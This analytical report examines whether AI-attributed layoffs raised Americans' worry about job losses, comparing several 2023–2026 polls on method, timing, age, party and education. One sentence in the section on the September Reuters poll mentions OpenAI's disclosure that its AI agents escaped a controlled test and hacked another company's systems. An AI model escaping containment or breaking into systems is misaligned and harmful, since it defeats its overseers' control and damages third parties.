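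The 2025 result shows that concern about AI and jobs was widespread before the announcements, but it does not measure how many people feared job losses in their own household. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* lists other worries from the same poll, including political chaos, electricity use and the replacement of in-person relationships, but none about job losses at home.

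### The comparison with 2023

Reuters reported that concern about the increased use of AI had risen from 68% in 2023 to 73%. The two polls asked about the same subject but used different methods. The 2023 poll drew its 4,415 respondents from Ipsos's ordinary online panel, other companies' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people on other websites (Ipsos, 2023). None of these methods gives every American household a known chance of selection. Ipsos later changed its method, and by January 2024 it was using KnowledgePanel for a Reuters poll (Ipsos, 2024).

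The five-point rise is probably not due to chance alone. Ipsos put the uncertainty of the 2023 result at 3.3 points after adjusting for weighting. Combined with the 1.5 points for 2026, that gives a margin of about 3.6 points for the difference. But this calculation assumes that both samples represented the public equally well. People who join online panels or click on survey links may be more comfortable with technology than those Ipsos recruits by post. If so, the difference in samples could account for some or all of the rise.

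The answer choices may have differed too. In 2026, 7% of respondents said they were not sure how concerned they were about the increased use of AI. If the 2023 questionnaire did not offer that answer, some unsure people would have had to choose between concerned and not concerned, so the two percentages would not be fully comparable. Questions with the same code may also be worded differently. A question about voting in the 2026 elections has a code from 2024, which suggests that Ipsos sometimes updates old questions without changing their codes.

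Even a real rise in concern would be weak evidence that the layoffs caused it. The first poll took place in May 2023, about two and a half years before the wave of layoffs began, so concern could have risen in between. The public was also already thinking about AI and unemployment. In that poll, 62% said companies that replaced workers with AI should pay a penalty to offset the increase in unemployment.

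### What the published results leave out

In the questions it published, Ipsos did not ask whether people had heard about the layoffs at Intuit, Block or any other company, whether they knew someone who had lost a job to AI, or what had made them concerned. Reuters quoted Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey who suspected that AI had played a role in the recent loss of her job writing letters to officials. Her worry came from her own job loss, which would not appear on any list of corporate layoffs.

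Most people may not have followed the layoff announcements. In the same poll, Ipsos asked how much people had heard about two well-covered Senate candidates, Graham Platner in Maine and Ken Paxton in Texas. Of all respondents, 63% had heard nothing about Platner and 52% had heard nothing about Paxton. A similar question about AI layoffs would have shown how many people could have been reacting to them.

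Ipsos may have asked such a question. It held back many of its questions for later release, including one from the same list as the household question, four just before the item on regular AI use, and everything after the items on AI and jobs. If any of these covered the layoffs, Ipsos could compare concern among people who had heard of them and people who had not. Any difference would need careful interpretation, because people who already fear for their jobs may pay more attention to news about layoffs.

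## Whether the job cuts raised public worry

Ipsos apparently had no earlier result for the household question, so the 53% alone cannot show whether the layoffs made people more worried. Other pollsters have asked Americans similar questions more than once, and their results give a rough idea of how much worry rose and when.

Months of news about layoffs at Amazon, Block, Meta and Intuit may have made people fear for jobs at home. Alternatively, most of these people may have been worried before October 2025, or become worried for other reasons, such as executives' forecasts, their own use of AI or pessimism about the economy. Both explanations could be partly right, but they predict different poll results.

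| What to check | If layoff news raised the worry | If the worry was older or came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Polls before October 2025 | clearly fewer people worried | nearly as many people worried |
| Polls after the largest announcements | worry climbs | little change |
| Other complaints about AI | rise more slowly than worry about jobs | rise about as fast |
| Who worries | mostly people in jobs like those cut, or people who followed the news | people in all kinds of jobs |

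### Worry before October 2025

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 18 August 2025, 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses from AI (Reuters, 2025). Amazon announced its first round of layoffs ten weeks later. The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* puts unemployment that July at 4.2%. Employers had attributed almost no job cuts to AI in the first half of the year. Neither high unemployment nor a wave of AI layoffs can explain the poll result.

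Far fewer people feared for their own jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked workers three times how concerned they are that AI "may make your job obsolete". In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, 24% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was no higher in April 2025, at 21%, even though chatbots had become more capable.

The early polls therefore show that the general fear existed before the layoffs, but fears about people's own households, which the household question measures, may have grown since.

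### What changed when pollsters repeated a question

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 800 who had jobs, 30% were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Among all adults, 70% expected advances in AI to decrease the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025.

Gallup asks workers a similar question, but about technology in general. Saad reported in September 2026 that the share who worried it could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27%. In a separate series with Bentley University, Gallup asks whether AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% think it will, up from 73% in 2025.

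Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, two weeks after the Reuters/Ipsos poll, for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US "over the next 20 years", a longer period than the Reuters/Ipsos poll asked about. The share who answered "fewer jobs" was 71%, up from 64% in August 2024.

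| Poll | What people feared or expected | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, workers | AI could make their own job obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) | +9 |
| Saad, workers | technology could make their own job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) | +7 |
| Quinnipiac University, all adults | fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
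| Gallup, all adults | fewer US jobs within ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
| Pew Research Center, all adults | fewer US jobs within 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |

All five results rose, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Quinnipiac's result for workers rose nine points. Its margin of error for workers was 4.3 points in 2026, and if its 2025 sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than six points.

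The timing also gives some support to the view that layoffs raised worry. Concern among the workers Quinnipiac interviewed had slipped from 24% to 21%, and the share of adults in Gallup's series who expected AI to reduce jobs had slipped from 75% to 73%. Both figures then rose during a year that included the first AI-attributed layoffs at large companies.

But the polls don't show exactly when the change happened. About half of the time between Quinnipiac's last two polls fell before October 2025. Quinnipiac finished interviewing in March, before employers announced nearly half of the roughly 125,000 job cuts they attributed to AI from October to May. The layoffs at Meta, Cloudflare and Intuit came after the interviews, so they could not have contributed to the nine-point rise, though those at Block and Amazon might have.

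The increases are also small compared with the worry that already existed. Among workers, the earlier result was 70% as large as the later one in Quinnipiac's poll and 74% as large in Gallup's. If household worry grew in the same proportion, the 53% would have been 37% to 39% about a year earlier, or 44% to 46% if it grew by the same number of points. These estimates are rough because people may answer differently when a question includes the rest of the household. But they suggest that at least two thirds of the worry Reuters reported was older than the wave of layoffs, and that the layoffs were only one possible cause of the rest.

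### Worry about jobs and dislike of AI

Americans became more critical of AI in several ways at once. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44%, and 64% expected the same in education, up from 54%. Layoffs don't obviously explain the change on education, so part of the increase in job worries could come from a broader decline in opinion of AI.

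Part of that change came from people making up their minds, since fewer declined to give an opinion in 2026. Comparing only the people who gave an opinion in each poll is fairer.

- More harm than good in daily life: 54% to 62%, up 8 points
- More harm than good in education: 63% to 70%, up 7 points
- Fewer job opportunities: 60% to 74%, up 14 points

Pessimism about jobs therefore rose almost twice as fast as the other two complaints. The contrast is larger in Pew's results, where the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points while the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose only from 51% to 52%. It had also been 52% in 2023.

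Gallup's results are less clear. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, a slightly larger increase than in the share who expected AI to reduce jobs. But the 39% was about the same as in 2023, while the 79% who expected fewer jobs was the highest in the series.

Something specific to work therefore seems to have made people more worried, but it could have been slow hiring rather than layoffs. Pew and Gallup both found the largest increases among adults under 30, whose main problem in the employment data was finding a first job. The share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's survey and from 62% to 75% in Gallup's. Among people aged 50 to 64, Pew's figure rose by only three points.

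Layoffs may explain more of the change among established workers. Gallup found a nine-point rise, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59. Most people that age are not looking for a first job and have more to lose from a dismissal. But Gallup asked about the whole country, so some may have been thinking of their children instead.

Polls differ on whether young adults are now the most pessimistic. They were in Quinnipiac's poll, where 81% of adults born since 1997 expected fewer job opportunities. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults with YouGov from 13 to 15 May, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. It also reported that, throughout the past year, a majority of Americans had expected AI to reduce jobs, so the belief did not depend on that month's announcements.

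### Before and after the April and May layoffs

The best-timed survey is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Centre. Researchers there questioned 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times. Between the two rounds, Snap, Meta, Coinbase, Cloudflare, Cisco and Intuit announced layoffs, and AI-attributed cuts reached a monthly record.

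The researchers did not repeat any question about jobs. In the first round, they asked people how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, and 29% were worried. In the second, they asked what effect AI would have on employment over ten years, and 58% expected a negative one. Because the questions measure different things, the gap between the two figures doesn't show whether worry changed.

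In both rounds of the survey, respondents gave their views on AI's overall effect on the US over the next ten years. The share expecting a negative effect fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change small enough to be chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true change was probably between a fall of 7.2 points and a rise of 2.4 points. The answers of people who took part in both rounds shifted in the same direction.

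The survey picked up a large rise in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, from 49% to 61% over the same four months. So if the spring layoffs had turned many Americans against AI as a whole, Annenberg's researchers would probably have noticed that too.

The share of people who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI did not rise either, at 78% in the first round and 76% in the second. But news about layoffs may have replaced other AI news. The layoffs could also have increased fear for jobs without changing people's overall opinion of AI. Pew's results show that this can happen. Annenberg's results are evidence against a general backlash in the spring, but they don't show whether the layoffs made people more worried about jobs.

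In the summer after the Reuters/Ipsos poll, employers attributed far fewer cuts to AI than they had in the spring. Yet Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported in September that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the most since Ipsos began asking in March. If layoff announcements had been driving opinion, one might have expected it to improve.

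The three-point rise could be chance, since the poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of three points. The public also had other reasons for concern by then, including OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Opinion of AI can evidently stay poor without continuing layoffs, but people may also remember the spring layoffs for longer than a few months.

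### 141 million people and 87,714 job cuts

Very few of the people who told Ipsos they were concerned could have lost a job to AI or lived with someone who had. About 162.8 million Americans were employed in May 2026. If 61% of adults were employed, as Pew found in 2025, the country had about 267 million adults. The 53% who were concerned would then be about 141 million people. Employers attributed 87,714 job cuts to AI from January to May, or about one for every 1,600 concerned adults.

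The table uses generous assumptions. It treats every cut as a real dismissal in the United States. The last two rows cover all of the roughly 125,000 cuts since October 2025, and the final row assumes that 100 other adults knew each dismissed person and that no two of the dismissed shared an acquaintance.

| Group | People | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about their household | 141 million | 53% |
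| AI-attributed cuts, January to May 2026 | 87,714 | 0.03% |
| Cuts since October, with two other adults in each household | 375,000 | 0.14% |
| Cuts since October, with 100 acquaintances each | 12.6 million | 4.7% |

Even on the last assumption, fewer than one in ten concerned adults would have known somebody whose employer blamed AI.

People may also suspect AI, as the freelance writer Jennifer Schalhoub did, when the employer has not named it. US employers laid off or dismissed about 1.7 million people a month, or nearly 14 million from October to May. If one in ten of them suspected AI and each lived with two other adults, about 4 million people, or 1.5% of adults, would have direct experience.

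Most of the 53% must therefore have based their concern on what they had read, heard or expected, so layoffs could have raised the figure substantially only through news and conversation. People can still reasonably worry about a danger that has not reached them.

News of the layoffs could plausibly have reached most people. In the June Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents had heard at least a little about debates over building data centres for AI. Layoffs at companies whose products people use every day may have attracted at least as much attention.

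Challenger, Gray & Christmas published May's record figure for job cuts attributed to AI on 4 June, while Ipsos was interviewing. Ipsos could compare people who answered on 3 June with those who answered later, although early respondents may differ from late ones. The news probably had little effect on worry, because AI had already been the leading reason for cuts in the two previous monthly reports. The Center Square's poll of 2,585 registered voters, in which 70% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, ended the day the report came out, so most respondents had probably not heard about the record.

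A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a story about Intuit's layoffs or an unrelated business story, then ask everyone the household question. The difference between the groups' answers would measure the effect of the layoff news. A third group could read the layoff story with the executives' statement that AI had nothing to do with the decision. If this group worried less than those who read the story without the denial, the way reporters described the layoffs would matter as well as the layoffs themselves. But an effect measured minutes after reading could fade within days or grow much larger after months of similar headlines.

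### Forecasts by executives

Executives had been predicting job losses before most of the layoffs happened. Amazon's Andy Jassy published his forecast of a smaller corporate workforce in June 2025, two months before the poll in which 71% of respondents feared permanent job losses. Forecasts like his could explain why so many people were concerned even though employers then attributed almost no cuts to AI.

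CBS News found that large majorities of Americans also think AI companies encourage people to use AI partly because they want to replace workers. People who believe this could worry about a job in their household even without a layoff announcement.

The effects of forecasts and layoffs on public worry are hard to separate, because some announcements contained both. In the letter announcing that Block would cut its workforce by two fifths, Jack Dorsey predicted that most other companies would do the same within a year. Readers who did not work for Block had more reason to fear the prediction than the layoffs. If such letters raised worry, the layoffs still contributed, because a forecast is more convincing from an employer who has already acted on it.

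### Personal use of AI

People may also become worried when they use AI and see it do part of their job. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 24% of Americans said they used AI tools often, up from 17% the previous autumn. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that concern among workers rose nine points.

People who use AI more are not clearly more worried about their jobs. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 42% of workers who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month were worried about losing their job or hours, compared with 39% of those who had used it a few times at most and 46% of those who had not used it. The survey had only 195 non-users, many of them not working, so the small differences may be due to chance.

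Using AI could still have opposite effects on different people. A translator who tries a chatbot may become alarmed, while an accountant who sees its mistakes may feel safer, and these effects would cancel out in an average. But the results make it unlikely that growing use explains most of the rise in worry.

### Party and the wider economy

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every poll that compares them, but a stable gap between the parties cannot explain why worry rose. A change of government cannot explain the nine-point rise between Quinnipiac's two recent polls either, because the same president was in office for both.

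General pessimism about employment is a more serious alternative explanation. In another Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,262 adults, taken from 18 to 22 June, 52% said that employment and jobs were on the wrong track, and 61% said the same of the national economy (Ipsos, 2026). People who think the job market is getting worse may be more afraid of anything that could cost them a job.

If this were the main cause, however, worry about AI should divide the parties much more than it does. In the late-June poll, 77% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans thought jobs were on the wrong track, a gap of 54 points. The gap on the household question was only 14 points. Two weeks earlier, 47% of Republicans had been concerned about AI putting someone at home out of work. Even if every Republican who was pessimistic about jobs shared that concern, about half of the Republicans concerned about AI did not think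 jobs in general were on the wrong track.

The economy also changed too little to explain much of the rise. Unemployment was 4.2% in July 2025 and 4.3% in May 2026. Job satisfaction did not fall either. In a separate survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of employed people were satisfied with their work in June 2026, compared with 81% a year earlier. People can like a job they expect to lose, but the result does not suggest that workers had become gloomier in general.

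Low hiring is the economic condition most likely to have added to the worry. Losing a job is more frightening when few employers are hiring, even if the chance of losing it stays the same. Low hiring could therefore have raised concern about AI even if no employer had attributed layoffs to it.

### Worry across education levels

Reuters reported that people's worry about their households differed little by education. Many of the job cuts were at technology companies, and they often affected managers, engineers and office staff, most of whom have degrees. If people worried mainly because workers like them were losing jobs, college graduates should have been more worried than others.

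Other polls also found little sign of extra worry among people whose jobs most resembled those cut. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In The Center Square's poll, about 40% of voters with no education beyond high school were very concerned about AI replacing their jobs, compared with 36% of all voters.

The Center Square's figures need some caution, because 72% of people aged 65 and over said they were concerned, and most people of that age have no job to lose. Many were probably thinking of other people's jobs. But its results by education agree with Quinnipiac's in that neither shows office workers or graduates to be the most afraid.

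This counts against the idea that people compared themselves closely with the employees being dismissed, but layoff news could still have increased worry among people in very different jobs. A lorry driver who reads that AI can replace programmers may conclude that no job is safe, and a warehouse worker may remember reports about Amazon's robots.

Graduates may also have had more reason than others to be hopeful. Reuters found that 50% of them used AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees. In a June Ipsos survey, nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, but only one in five workers with no more than a high school education did. Graduates could therefore have faced a greater risk without being more worried, because more of them expected to benefit.

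Similar levels of worry across groups in June also do not show that worry rose by similar amounts. Suppose that a year earlier 40% of graduates and 53% of everyone else had been concerned, and that layoffs at technology companies then raised the graduates' figure to 53%. Ipsos would have found no difference by education in June, even though the layoffs had raised worry only among graduates.
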